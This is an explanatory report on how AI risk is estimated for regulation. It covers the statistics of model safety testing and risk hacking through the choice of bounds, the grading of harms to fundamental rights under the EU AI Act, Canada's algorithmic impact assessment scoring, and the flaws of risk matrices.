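The estimate of zero is hard to defend, because a thousand good answers don't make a bad one impossible. A frequentist can avoid this mistake by reporting the upper bound, which is almost the same as the Bayesian 95% upper limit with a flat prior. The table shows a larger disagreement between the two Bayesians, who saw the same data.

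*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains why many risk scientists accept such differences. Frequencies do not capture epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, whereas a Bayesian probability is a statement of what an assessor believes given what they know. A reviewer can test that belief only if the assessor discloses the prior and the reasons for it. In the informed case above, nearly all the support for the low figure comes from the earlier chatbots, so the reviewer should spend more time on those than on the thousand tests. (Where no comparable systems exist, assessors may turn to estimates from experts.)

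### Why 1,000 tests may be worth fewer than 100

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single answer is weak evidence that the prompt is safe. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when given the same prompt again. The average rate was 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words) and 7.8% at zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness. One cause of the remaining variation is that providers process many users' requests in batches, which can slightly alter the calculations.

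Someone who wants a harmful answer can send the same prompt repeatedly. If the prompt succeeds 1% of the time, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. For deliberate misuse, the relevant probability is therefore often the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as the attacker can make.

Repeating each prompt gives a better estimate of how the model handles that prompt, but it reveals little about other prompts. For n prompts with k runs each, the standard error, which measures the typical error of an average score, is:

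Standard error = √(B/n + W/(n × k))

B is the variance between prompts and W is the variance between runs of the same prompt. If a model passes half its tests, with B = 0.09 and W = 0.16, a tester limited to 1,000 runs would get a standard error of 3.3 percentage points from running 100 prompts ten times each, but 1.6 points from running 1,000 different prompts once each. With only 100 prompts, no number of repeats could bring the standard error below 3 points.

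New prompts help less if they are close relatives of the old ones. Suppose a tester writes 50 situations in 20 different wordings each, and calls the result 1,000 tests. If ρ is the correlation between results within a group of m related prompts, the effective number of independent tests is roughly:

Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. Having no failures would then support a failure rate below about 3%, rather than the 0.3% the tester might report. The standard error would be 3.2 times the figure that assumes independence. This is realistic, since *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing model evaluations, cites earlier work in which correcting for related results more than tripled the standard error. According to the paper, a model's results can also differ between two runs by more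 than the published gap between two models.

Statisticians solved most of these problems long ago, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapted their formulas to language models by treating test questions as a sample from a larger population. Practice has been slower to change, and Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that approaches to measuring AI risk generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision.

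Official guidance began to fill the gap in 2026. In January NIST published a draft on automated testing and, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until the end of March. In February it published a report on statistical models. NIST's announcement of the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Assessing harm usually requires the second measure, which has wider error margins because the test contains only some of the possible questions. Among the 22 models NIST compared, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population.

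Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that the same AI agent often got different results on the same task. They pointed out that two agents with the same average score can need very different treatment. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its developer can fix or block them, but nobody can do that for an agent that fails different tasks from run to run. They also asked for reports on the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database equally.

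NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from an international network whose ten members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. It advises testers to run several trials per question, calculate in advance how many questions they need, report error margins, and use worst-case statistics when they assess risk. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and attempts to break through its safeguards, both of which an assessor needs in order to estimate the probability of harm.

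### Picking the lowest number

An honest assessor could defend many of these choices, which leaves plenty of room for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe.

Suppose a provider samples 100,000 real conversations with its chatbot and finds one serious harm. The observed rate is one in 100,000. A cautious assessor would report the 95% upper bound, about one in 21,000. The provider could instead report the 95% lower bound, about one in two million, on the grounds that regulators should not impose duties without firm evidence of danger. Over a year of 100 million conversations, these rates correspond to about 1,000, 4,700 and 50 serious harms respectively. The provider can also choose which event the probability describes, such as harm in a single conversation or harm to anyone within the year. A probability of one in two million per conversation sounds negligible, but it makes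 at least one serious harm almost certain within the year.

The provider could lower its risk estimate even further by collecting less data, which is the example Gasiola and colleagues give. If the true rate of harm is one in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no harm. In that case the frequentist estimate of the probability is zero, and since risk combines probability with severity, the calculated risk is also zero, however severe the harm would be.

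Requiring providers to report the upper bound would reverse this incentive, because a provider with only 1,000 clean tests would have to report 0.3%, about 60 times the upper bound from the larger sample. But a small company with a very safe product would look dangerous simply because it could not afford many tests. With 10,000 clean tests, it could not report a rate below about 0.03%.

Gasiola and colleagues think no single interpretation of probability suits every case, so they propose requiring estimates under several. For the chatbot, a regulator might ask for the rate of harm per conversation, the rate per user and the expected number of harms a year, each with a best estimate and an upper bound. A provider could still argue for the lowest figure, but the regulator would see the others alongside it.

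Some of these estimates would take almost no extra work, since anyone with the test results can calculate both bounds and multiply them by the number of conversations. Others need new data. The paper says that searching billions of records, running extensive simulations and tracing harms far beyond the system itself would burden small and medium-sized companies most, but it gives no figures. Under its proposal, regulators could concentrate this effort on the most severe harms. Estimates per user also reduce privacy, because the assessor has to link a person's conversations together. Privacy restrictions prevented Sharma and colleagues from following a user from one conversation to the next.

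The regulator would also find a threshold much harder to apply to six estimates, some above it and some below, than to one. Unless the regulator decides in advance which estimates to require and which one to compare with the threshold, the argument over the right interpretation will start later, once the company knows which answer it needs.

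## Can harm to fundamental rights be measured?

To assess a risk, an assessor needs to combine the probability of a harm with its severity. The severity of a factory accident can be measured in deaths, days in hospital and repair bills. When a CV-screening tool rejects a mother because of her career break, or a camera recognises a passer-by's face, much of the harm is to a fundamental right, and lawyers disagree about whether that can be measured.

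### The case against measurement

One objection is that rights have no common unit. Money works tolerably well for the right to property, but freedom of expression and a fair trial have no obvious price. Gasiola and colleagues report that the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act ruled out quantifying harm to these rights, at least in euros.

An interference can also be invisible to the person who suffers it. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) cites an example from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, in which a platform promises to anonymise its users' data but does it so badly that outsiders can re-identify them. The users feel safe and see no reason to complain. Applicants rejected by a biased CV tool can't tell that they were harmed either, because they get the same email as every other rejected applicant. An assessor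 who measured severity by counting complaints might miss both harms.

The deepest objection is that gains to other people do not offset a breach of someone's rights. Suppose a hiring tool slightly improves the prospects of 9,900 applicants, raising each one's welfare by 2 points on some scale, but shuts out 100 others because of their ethnicity, lowering each one's welfare by 100 points. The gains total 19,800 points and the losses 10,000, so the tool looks beneficial. Under EU equality law, those gains would not justify the exclusion.

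The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave made this kind of argument about EU data protection law in 2022. They accept that breaches differ in culpability, in the number of people affected and in magnitude (reading one private letter is not the same as reading five years of diaries), but they deny that this makes violations easy to rank from trivial to serious. Where a technology is new, they would treat the risk to a right as uncertainty about whether a use violates it. A "30% risk" would then mean something like a 30% chance that a court would find a violation, not a 30% chance that somebody gets hurt. Malgieri and Santos object that assessors could then do little more than compare a use with "clear" violations, and people disagree about which violations are clear.

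### What courts already do

Courts routinely grade how serious an interference with rights is, because they have to decide whether a public interest is strong enough to justify it. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case on communications data, the EU's Court of Justice held that this decision requires "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

How serious the Court considers an interference to be can decide the case. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it considered laws that made telecoms companies keep everyone's traffic and location data, and held that the interference was so serious that only the fight against serious crime could justify it. Two years later, in *Ministerio Fiscal*, Spanish police wanted the names of people who had put SIM cards into a stolen phone. The Court found this interference much less serious, so the police could seek the names even for an ordinary robbery.

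Courts also sometimes award damages. In *Bindl*, the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. The award compensated one person for one transfer and did not set a price for data protection. A company that multiplied €400 by its number of users to see whether a breach would be profitable would be making the kind of calculation the critics fear.

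A court grades how serious an interference with a right is after hearing both sides argue about particular facts. A hospital or bank assessing an AI system has to make that judgement in advance, for people it has not met, and usually wants to use the system. The case law is therefore good evidence that seriousness comes in degrees, but weaker evidence that a deployer can judge the degree reliably.

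### Interferences come in degrees

Malgieri and Santos distinguish violations of a right from interferences with it. A violation either happened or didn't, while an interference is anything that affects a right and can be slight or severe. In their privacy example, staring at someone in a crowd is a slight interference, filming them there is more severe, filming them through their living-room window is more severe still, and filming them in the toilet is close to the most severe possible. A court may decide that a violation begins somewhere along this range, but interferences differ in severity wherever it draws that line.

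To place an interference on it, they start from the legal rules that protect the right and grade any breach from three angles.

| Angle | What the assessor looks at | For a CV tool that penalises career breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the law treats as serious, how long the breach lasts, how many people it could involve, whether it can be undone, how many separate rules it breaks | Possible sex discrimination in every hiring round while the tool is in use |
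| Subjective | How society, the affected group and the individuals themselves see it | Parents and carers may see it as a serious injustice, though most rejected applicants will never know |
| Consequences | Money, time, number of people affected, reversibility, health, lost opportunities | Lost interviews, lower income, a longer way back into work |

Each parameter gets a grade of low, medium or high. Malgieri and Santos reject any formula for combining the grades and want a person to judge the interference as a whole. They also leave out whether the breach was deliberate, because that affects the fine but not the victim's loss.

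Each of these measures has an acknowledged weakness. Counting broken rules can mislead, because a company that forgets to tell users they may withdraw consent arguably breaches four provisions of EU data protection law with a single omission. Individual perceptions are hard to collect before a system is in use, so the assessor has to ask people who resemble those the system will affect. Relying on experts for society's view may just hand them the political judgement.

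Their reason for concentrating on severity is less convincing. They argue that likelihood is easier to assess because it is more quantitative and scholars have developed better methods for it. But likelihood is also hard to assess when an AI system fails rarely, because ruling out a rare failure may take millions of tests.

### A structured assessment, step by step

The best-known procedure for this kind of judgement is HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted in 2024. It is guidance rather than law, and has four parts:

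1. The assessor describes the system and its setting, identifies the rights it could affect, and decides whether the risks justify a full assessment.
2. The assessor finds out who might be affected and consults them.
3. The assessor examines each possible impact in detail, including its severity and probability.
4. The assessor plans safeguards and ways for people to obtain a remedy.

The assessor then repeats the work when the system or its setting changes.

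In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), the lawyer Alessandro Mantelero presents a model he developed specifically for the EU's law. The model likewise moves from scoping to analysis to risk management, but breaks the analysis down further. Likelihood depends on the probability of harm and on how many people are exposed. Severity depends on the effort needed to overcome the harm and on its gravity, which covers intensity, consequences and duration. Malgieri and Santos find these elements important but not yet concrete enough to apply.

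Four criteria for severity recur in human rights practice: scale, scope, reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected. The UN's guiding principles on business and human rights use "scale" for how grave the impact is and "scope" for the number of people affected, but Malgieri and Santos use "scale" for the number of people. Two careful assessors could therefore grade different things under the same heading.

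Take a public hospital that plans to screen nurses' applications with the CV tool. It receives 2,000 applications a year, 600 of them from people who have had a career break. It talks to its recruiters, the nurses' union and a group of nurses who have returned to work after raising children. The recruiters admit that they seldom open the rejected pile. The returning nurses point out something the hospital had missed, that it is the only large employer in the area. Its assessment, with invented findings, might look like this:

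| | Non-discrimination | Protection of personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | High: a qualified nurse loses an interview for a reason linked to her sex | Medium: the tool may treat a gap as a sign of illness |
| Scope | High: 600 applicants a year | High: all 2,000 applicants |
| Reversibility | Hard to reverse: the post has gone by the time anyone notices | Fairly easy: the hospital can delete the inference |
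| Vulnerability | High: carers with few other employers nearby | Medium: higher for applicants with a health condition |
| **Severity** | **High** | **Medium** |
| **Likelihood** | **High**: nobody checks the rejections | **Medium**: the provider's documents leave it unclear |

The hospital decides to remove employment dates from CVs before the tool reads them, and to have a recruiter read every rejected application from a qualified nurse. When it grades the risks again, the likelihood of discrimination falls from high to low. Severity stays high, because a nurse whom both the tool and the recruiter wrongly reject loses as much as before. Safeguards often make a harm rarer or easier to correct without making it less severe.

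A reviewer can challenge almost every cell of this table, which is its main advantage over a bare label of "high risk". They could ask why 600 applicants count as high, or whether the recruiter will really read the rejected applications in a busy month. But the assessment gives no rule for combining the four graded criteria into one severity grade. A different assessor might think that a nurse can apply again next year, and grade the discrimination "medium".

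### Which template will deployers use?

The AI Office has not yet finalised the questionnaire that deployers will have to fill in under Article 27. The European Commission invited comments on a draft in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, but no final version appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The AI Office still has time, since the duty starts in December 2027.

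*Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended Article 27, under which the completed form itself goes to the authority, so the choice of questions will matter. The article requires a description of the "specific risks of harm" but not a grade for their severity. A template of open questions could therefore satisfy the article and still leave the authority unable to compare one hospital with another.

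Other bodies have produced forms that differ on the point in dispute. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded researchers. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), researchers grade likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. The Commission published Mantelero's note, but the note is not official EU guidance, according to its legal notice, so it does not show what the AI Office will choose.

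The data protection authority of Catalonia takes a similar approach in its free desktop software. The software rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026) in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. By contrast, *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* presents FRIAct, a method that combines a questionnaire with a matrix and calculates a numerical score for every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. FRIAct assesses each right separately, as Mantelero's note does, but expresses severity and probability as numbers.

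The length of these assessments is also a practical concern. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines the rights assessment with the data protection assessment many deployers already have to make, is 64 pages long. The European Union tried to limit duplication between the two assessments in its 2026 amendments, which let deployers refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in. That saves work on privacy, but a hospital that mostly copies its data protection assessment could easily overlook discrimination.

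### A rare, grave harm that passes the expected-risk test

The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person. The ban applies regardless of how often the system makes mistakes.

An expected-risk test could permit police to scan faces at a railway station for a day, outside the exceptions. Suppose the chance that a false match leads to a wrongful detention is one in 1,000, and an assessor gives that harm a severity of 100,000. The expected risk is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100, which is below the limit of 250 in Gasiola and colleagues' example, where the system scored 300.

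Giving wrongful detention a higher severity does not solve the problem. Under a limit L, a single harm of severity s passes whenever:

Probability < L / s

For the station, the cut-off is 0.25%. If the assessor rates the harm ten times as severe, the cut-off drops to 0.025%, but a more accurate system can still pass. Only an infinite severity rating would prevent this, and then every system with any chance of causing such a harm would fail.

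Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach. The regulator first asks how severe the interference could be, and spends effort on probability only if the answer is above a set line. With a line at 10,000, the two systems change places:

| System | Expected risk, limit 250 | Severity first, line at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition: 0.1% chance, severity 100,000 | 100: passes | Above the line: ban it or examine it further |
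| The other system: 30% chance, severity 1,000 | 300: fails | Below the line: no further examination |

Gasiola and colleagues find the same order, severity before likelihood, elsewhere in the Act. Annex III lists uses with severe potential effects, and only then can a provider argue under Article 6(3) that the actual risk is not significant. Some bans do mention likelihood, such as the one on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which applies if significant harm is "reasonably likely". Gasiola and colleagues treat this as a second step, after the judgement of severity. Their reading fits the structure of the Act well, but the definition of risk in Article 3 doesn't set an order, so a provider could still defend a different one.

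A severity-first regulator also need not demand millions of test runs for a system that could do little damage even if it failed. The drawback, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that a fairly common harm escapes attention. Gasiola and colleagues themselves give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly but may do serious damage together. The regulator would have to grade the accumulated effect on a user or a population, because each post alone would fall below the severity threshold.

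A defender of expected risk can reasonably reply that the assessor in the station example counted the wrong event. Wrongful detention is rare, but the system scans everybody, and each scan interferes with privacy. If 50,000 people pass through and each scan has a severity of 0.01, expected risk is 500 and the system fails. This corrects the result, but only because somebody chose 0.01. At 0.004, expected risk is 200 and the police may go ahead. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show which figure is right.

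### Weighing rights against other interests

Severity alone does not explain why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The interference may be much the same in both cases, but the purpose differs. Gasiola and colleagues therefore add a balancing exercise, which weighs the expected risk against the system's benefits, and the reduction in risk from regulating the system against the cost of regulating it. If a system interferes with the recognised core of a right, however, they hold that the harm always outweighs the purpose.

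In *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), which was based on a draft of the Act, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues want the weighing done for concrete scenarios rather than whole categories of use. They borrow a framework from the UN's climate panel that divides risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In the hospital's case, the hazard is the tool's treatment of career breaks, the exposure is the 600 applicants, the vulnerability includes the lack of other employers, and the response is the recruiter who reads the rejections. These factors interact, so the same tool would do less harm in a city with ten hospitals, even though its label under Annex III would be the same.

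They then test whether the legal burden on the system is proportionate, using the work of the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. His "weight formula" compares two competing principles:

Weight = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

I is how seriously a decision would affect each principle, A is the principle's importance in the abstract, and R is how reliable the evidence is. Alexy scores light, moderate and serious effects as 1, 2 and 4, and scores evidence as 1 if it is reliable and ½ if it is merely plausible. A result above 1 means the first principle prevails.

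One example is whether the CV tool should face the high-risk duties. Lifting them would have a serious effect on non-discrimination (4), on plausible evidence (½). Imposing them would have a moderate effect on the provider's freedom to do business (2), on reliable evidence (1). If both principles matter equally in the abstract, the result is (4 × ½) / (2 × 1) = 1, which is a tie. Alexy would leave a tie to the legislature.

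The tie comes from the spacing of the scale. With values of 1, 2 and 3, the result is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the provider wins. With 1, 3 and 9, it is 4.5/3 = 1.5 and the applicants win. All three scales put light below moderate and moderate below serious, so the assessor can't choose between them from the ranking alone. Alexy's defenders can fairly answer that the formula was meant to show the structure of a legal argument, not to replace it. But then a company shouldn't be able to rely on the result as a calculation.

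### Do ordered grades escape the objection?

Some decisions about harm to fundamental rights don't require a common unit of measurement. A severity-first rule depends only on whether a harm is above or below the threshold, so it makes no difference whether "very high" is worth 4 or 40. The same is true when a hospital decides which of two threats to the same right to deal with first.

Trade-offs between rights are harder. To find out whether a CV tool discriminates by ethnicity, its provider may need data on applicants' ethnicity, and collecting that data interferes with their privacy. Rating one risk "high" and the other "medium" doesn't settle how much privacy to give up, because ratings for different rights have no fixed relation to each other. The 2026 amendments deal with this conflict by setting conditions instead of using a scale. A provider may use such data only if other data, including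 synthetic data, would not work, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias.

Yeung and Bygrave's side can object to grading severity partly by the number of people affected, because discrimination against a small minority will tend to get a lower grade than the same treatment of a large group. An assessor might lower the hospital's grade to "medium" because only twelve of the 2,000 applicants were Roma nurses, and "medium" makes the harm sound tolerable. The verbal grade would then involve the same averaging that the critics reject.

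The strongest answer from those who favour grading is that people who refuse to grade harms still rank them. A hospital with one data analyst and an AI tool that puts three rights at risk will deal with one of them first, and if it writes down no grades, nobody can check why. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) also defends rankings, on the grounds that precise severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary. It cites earlier work in which curators of an AI incident database often rated the severity of the same incident differently. In the paper's own experiments, the ranking of broad types of harm stayed stable when the researchers varied the order of severity and added noise to the ratings. This offers some reassurance to a regulator setting priorities across a whole field, but it does not show that two people would grade the hospital's tool alike.

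A simpler remedy for the problem of the twelve nurses is to ask whether the tool's use is lawful before grading anything. If the tool rejects them because of their ethnicity, the hospital cannot lawfully use it that way, regardless of the grade for scope. The hospital then needs grades only to assess interferences that might be lawful and to decide which safeguards to build first. This works less well for a new kind of system on which no court has yet ruled, because the hospital's lawyers can only guess whether it is lawful.

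## What do scores and risk matrices add, and where do they mislead?

The hospital that graded its CV tool had no rule for combining several grades into one. A risk matrix supplies such a rule. It is a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. The assessor picks a band on each side and reads off the colour of the cell where they meet. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, green usually means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means unacceptable without mitigation. Many organisations also number the bands and multiply the two numbers, which is how the CV tool got its score of 12 (4 for probability times 3 for severity).

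*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the UK government's National Risk Register as its example of semi-quantitative estimation. The register compares threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on a matrix with five likelihood bands, which are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

A risk matrix needs little data, which suits new AI systems, and a regulator with 500 assessments on file can sort them by score in seconds. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, says that they produce timely results in risk workshops and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating itself. But a regulator who receives only the score misses those discussions.

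### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they automate decisions about people. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. (An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had the 51 and 34 questions that Irigoyen and colleagues counted.)

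The risk questions produce a raw score of up to 169 points, with up to 55 for data, 52 for the impact on people and the environment, and 62 for the project, system, algorithm and type of decision. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score only if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level and therefore the department's duties. The table shows some of these duties from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

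| Level | Score | Expert review | Who makes the decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | Nobody in particular |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | Nobody in particular |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The head of the department |
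| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

(At Levels II to IV, a department could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.)

Suppose a system that decides benefit claims has a raw score of 95, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. With 61 of 77 mitigation points, the department gets no deduction. One more point takes it past the 80% mark, which cuts the score to about 81, or 48%, and moves the system to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision on each claim. Because the rule counts only the total, the department can still get the deduction while missing 15 points, even if they were for the most important safeguard.

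Not knowing an answer can also lower a department's score, because the instructions say to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. If the department in the example could not answer risk questions that should have added 12 points, its raw score would be 83, or 49%, and the system would again be at Level II. A cautious rule would assign the highest score until the department found out the answer. The department must complete the questionnaire again before the system goes live, so it has a chance to fill the gaps, but the scoring gives it no incentive to do so.

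The tool adds up points and has no separate scale for likelihood, so it is not a matrix. Adding the points assumes that one for sensitive data is equal to one for an irreversible decision. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact would have only 31% of the maximum total score from those points, and would need about 34 more from other areas to reach Level III. By contrast, Gasiola and colleagues find that the EU AI Act puts severity first.

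Canada's method is more open. The scoring code is open source, so anyone can enter a department's answers in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* and check the total. Departments must also publish their results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the employment insurance workload show a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30. A reader can tell that the safeguards earned no deduction and that the system, at Level I, needed no peer review. Comparing it with a newer system is harder because, as the World Privacy Forum (2024) notes, the questions and the scoring have changed over the years, and the officials who run the tool call it a work in progress.

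### How a smaller risk gets the higher rating

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of risk matrices and finds that they can rank risks in the wrong order. For example, a matrix might have likelihood bands of 1–10% and 10–100%, and a severity band of €1 million to €10 million. It could rate an 11% chance of losing €2 million above a 9% chance of losing €9 million, even though the expected loss is €220,000 for the first and €810,000 for the second.

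| | Probability | Loss | Likelihood band | Severity band | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 9% | €9 million | Lower | €1–10 million | €810,000 |
| Risk B | 11% | €1.1 million | Higher | €1–10 million | €121,000 |

Risk B gets a higher score than risk A because both are in the same severity band and B's likelihood is just above the cutoff for a higher band. Yet A's expected loss is 6.7 times as large as B's.

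An organisation that spends money according to these ratings will waste some of it. A safeguard that cuts the probability of B from 11% to 9% moves B down a band but saves only €22,000 in expected losses. Cutting the probability of A from 9% to 2% saves €630,000, but A stays in the same band, so the matrix shows no improvement. Cox concluded that a matrix's categories alone are not enough to allocate resources effectively.

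A risk matrix leaves many pairs of risks unranked because they share a rating. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, for example less than 10%.

He shows that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for risks whose probability falls as their severity rises. Suppose a matrix scores both quantities from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. It rates a risk "low" if both scores fall in the lower half and "medium" if only one does. Suppose also that the probability and severity of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 then has an expected harm (probability times severity) of 0.14 and rates "low", while a risk with probability 0.7 and severity 0.05 has an expected harm of only 0.035 and rates "medium". The matrix ranks every pair of a "low" and a "medium" risk the wrong way round,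 whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right. An AI system that makes many trivial mistakes and very few grave ones has roughly this inverse relationship between probability and severity.

Matrix ratings can also be ambiguous, especially when the severity of a harm is uncertain. Bad advice from a medical chatbot might cause a rash or a death, so two assessors could justify ratings at opposite ends of the severity scale. The UK register reduces this problem by rating the "reasonable worst-case" scenario, although assessors still have to agree on what is reasonable.

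### Would better colours help?

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out Cox's three conditions for colouring a risk matrix sensibly. First, every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one. Second, a steady increase in probability and severity must not take a risk from green to red without passing through another colour. Third, equally large risks should get the same colour, though this can hold only for red and green. No grid can achieve it everywhere, because risks with the same expected harm lie on a curve, while the edges of the cells are straight, so the curve always cuts through cells that also contain larger and smaller risks.

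For a matrix with three colours and three equal bands on each side, only one colouring satisfies all three conditions.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Medium probability** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low probability** | Green | Green | Green |

Few safety regulators would accept this table, because it colours a 33% chance of the worst possible outcome green. The bands are equal, so "low" probability runs up to 33%. The expected harm of that risk is 0.33. A risk in the middle cell with a probability and severity of 0.34 each is yellow, even though its expected harm is only 0.12. Even the one permitted colouring therefore ranks some risks in the wrong order.

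Organisations colour their matrices by intuition or copy the company template. According to JPT's account of a review of 30 papers, most of the papers used colours inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones.

Cox's conditions assume that risk is probability multiplied by severity. A regulator who puts severity first might colour the bottom right cell red on purpose, because a grave harm deserves attention even when it is unlikely. That would be a defensible policy, but a reader can't distinguish it from a mistake unless the regulator explains it. Cox recommended using matrices with caution, and only with careful explanations of the judgements built into them.

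### Why 4 × 3 is not really 12

The numbers on a risk matrix are usually ordinal, meaning they give only the order of the bands. A risk in likelihood band 4 is more likely than one in band 3, but the numbers don't show by how much. Any other set of rising numbers would record the same judgements, so multiplying likelihood by severity can rank the same risks differently depending on which set is used.

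Suppose one risk is in likelihood band 1 and severity band 5, and another is in likelihood band 2 and severity band 3. With the usual labels of 1 to 5, the first scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the second scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the second looks worse. But each likelihood band in the UK register is about five times as likely as the one below. If severity rises in the same way, the labels that reflect these ratios are 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The first risk then scores 1 × 625 = 625 and the second scores 5 × 25 = 125, so the first is five times worse. Alexy's weight formula gave different winners for the same reason.

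When every band is the same multiple of the one below, an assessor can get a sound rough ranking by adding the band numbers instead of multiplying them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In this example, the sums are 6 for the first risk and 5 for the second, which is the right order. This works only if someone has established that the severity bands have constant ratios, and usually nobody has done so for a scale that runs from "minor" to "catastrophic".

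The labels also affect how people read a finished matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in which 2,699 people answered questions about flood risks after seeing either a matrix or a paragraph of text. The matrices were not always better than the text. People understood them better when the labels rose in multiples (1, 5, 25 and so on) than when they ran from 1 to 5. Making the cells larger towards the dangerous corner, as the UK did in its 2020 register, also seemed to help a little. But people using this shape got only 11 of 18 questions right when comparing risks, the task matrices are meant to help with, according to *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the study.

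Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, advises assessors to spend their time mapping possible accidents and checking that the most important safeguards work, rather than debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

### Bands with stated odds

A more ambitious fix is to keep the bands but define them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method for general-purpose AI that borrows from nuclear power and aerospace. The method has nine likelihood levels. The highest covers odds from 1 in 10 up to certainty, and each of the next seven is ten times less likely than the one above. Everyday comparisons help assessors choose a level, such as a natural pregnancy with triplets for odds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Each probability applies to a stated period, such as one year or five, which removes one of the ambiguities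 that made "the probability of harm" easy to manipulate.

Severity has six levels, each with a written rubric that covers deaths, money, jobs, the environment and other kinds of harm.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
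| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

Assessors write a scenario and split it into steps. Suppose they put the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 50%, the chance that someone then misuses it within the year at 4%, and the chance that the misuse succeeds at 10%. The scenario's probability is 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. If it would kill about 50 people, its severity level is 2, and a lookup table gives a risk level of 4 on a scale from 0 to 9. Assessors who work as a team first estimate separately, then compare their reasons, and keep the highest estimate that survives. (A full numerical model would carry the probabilities through to the end instead of converting them into levels.)

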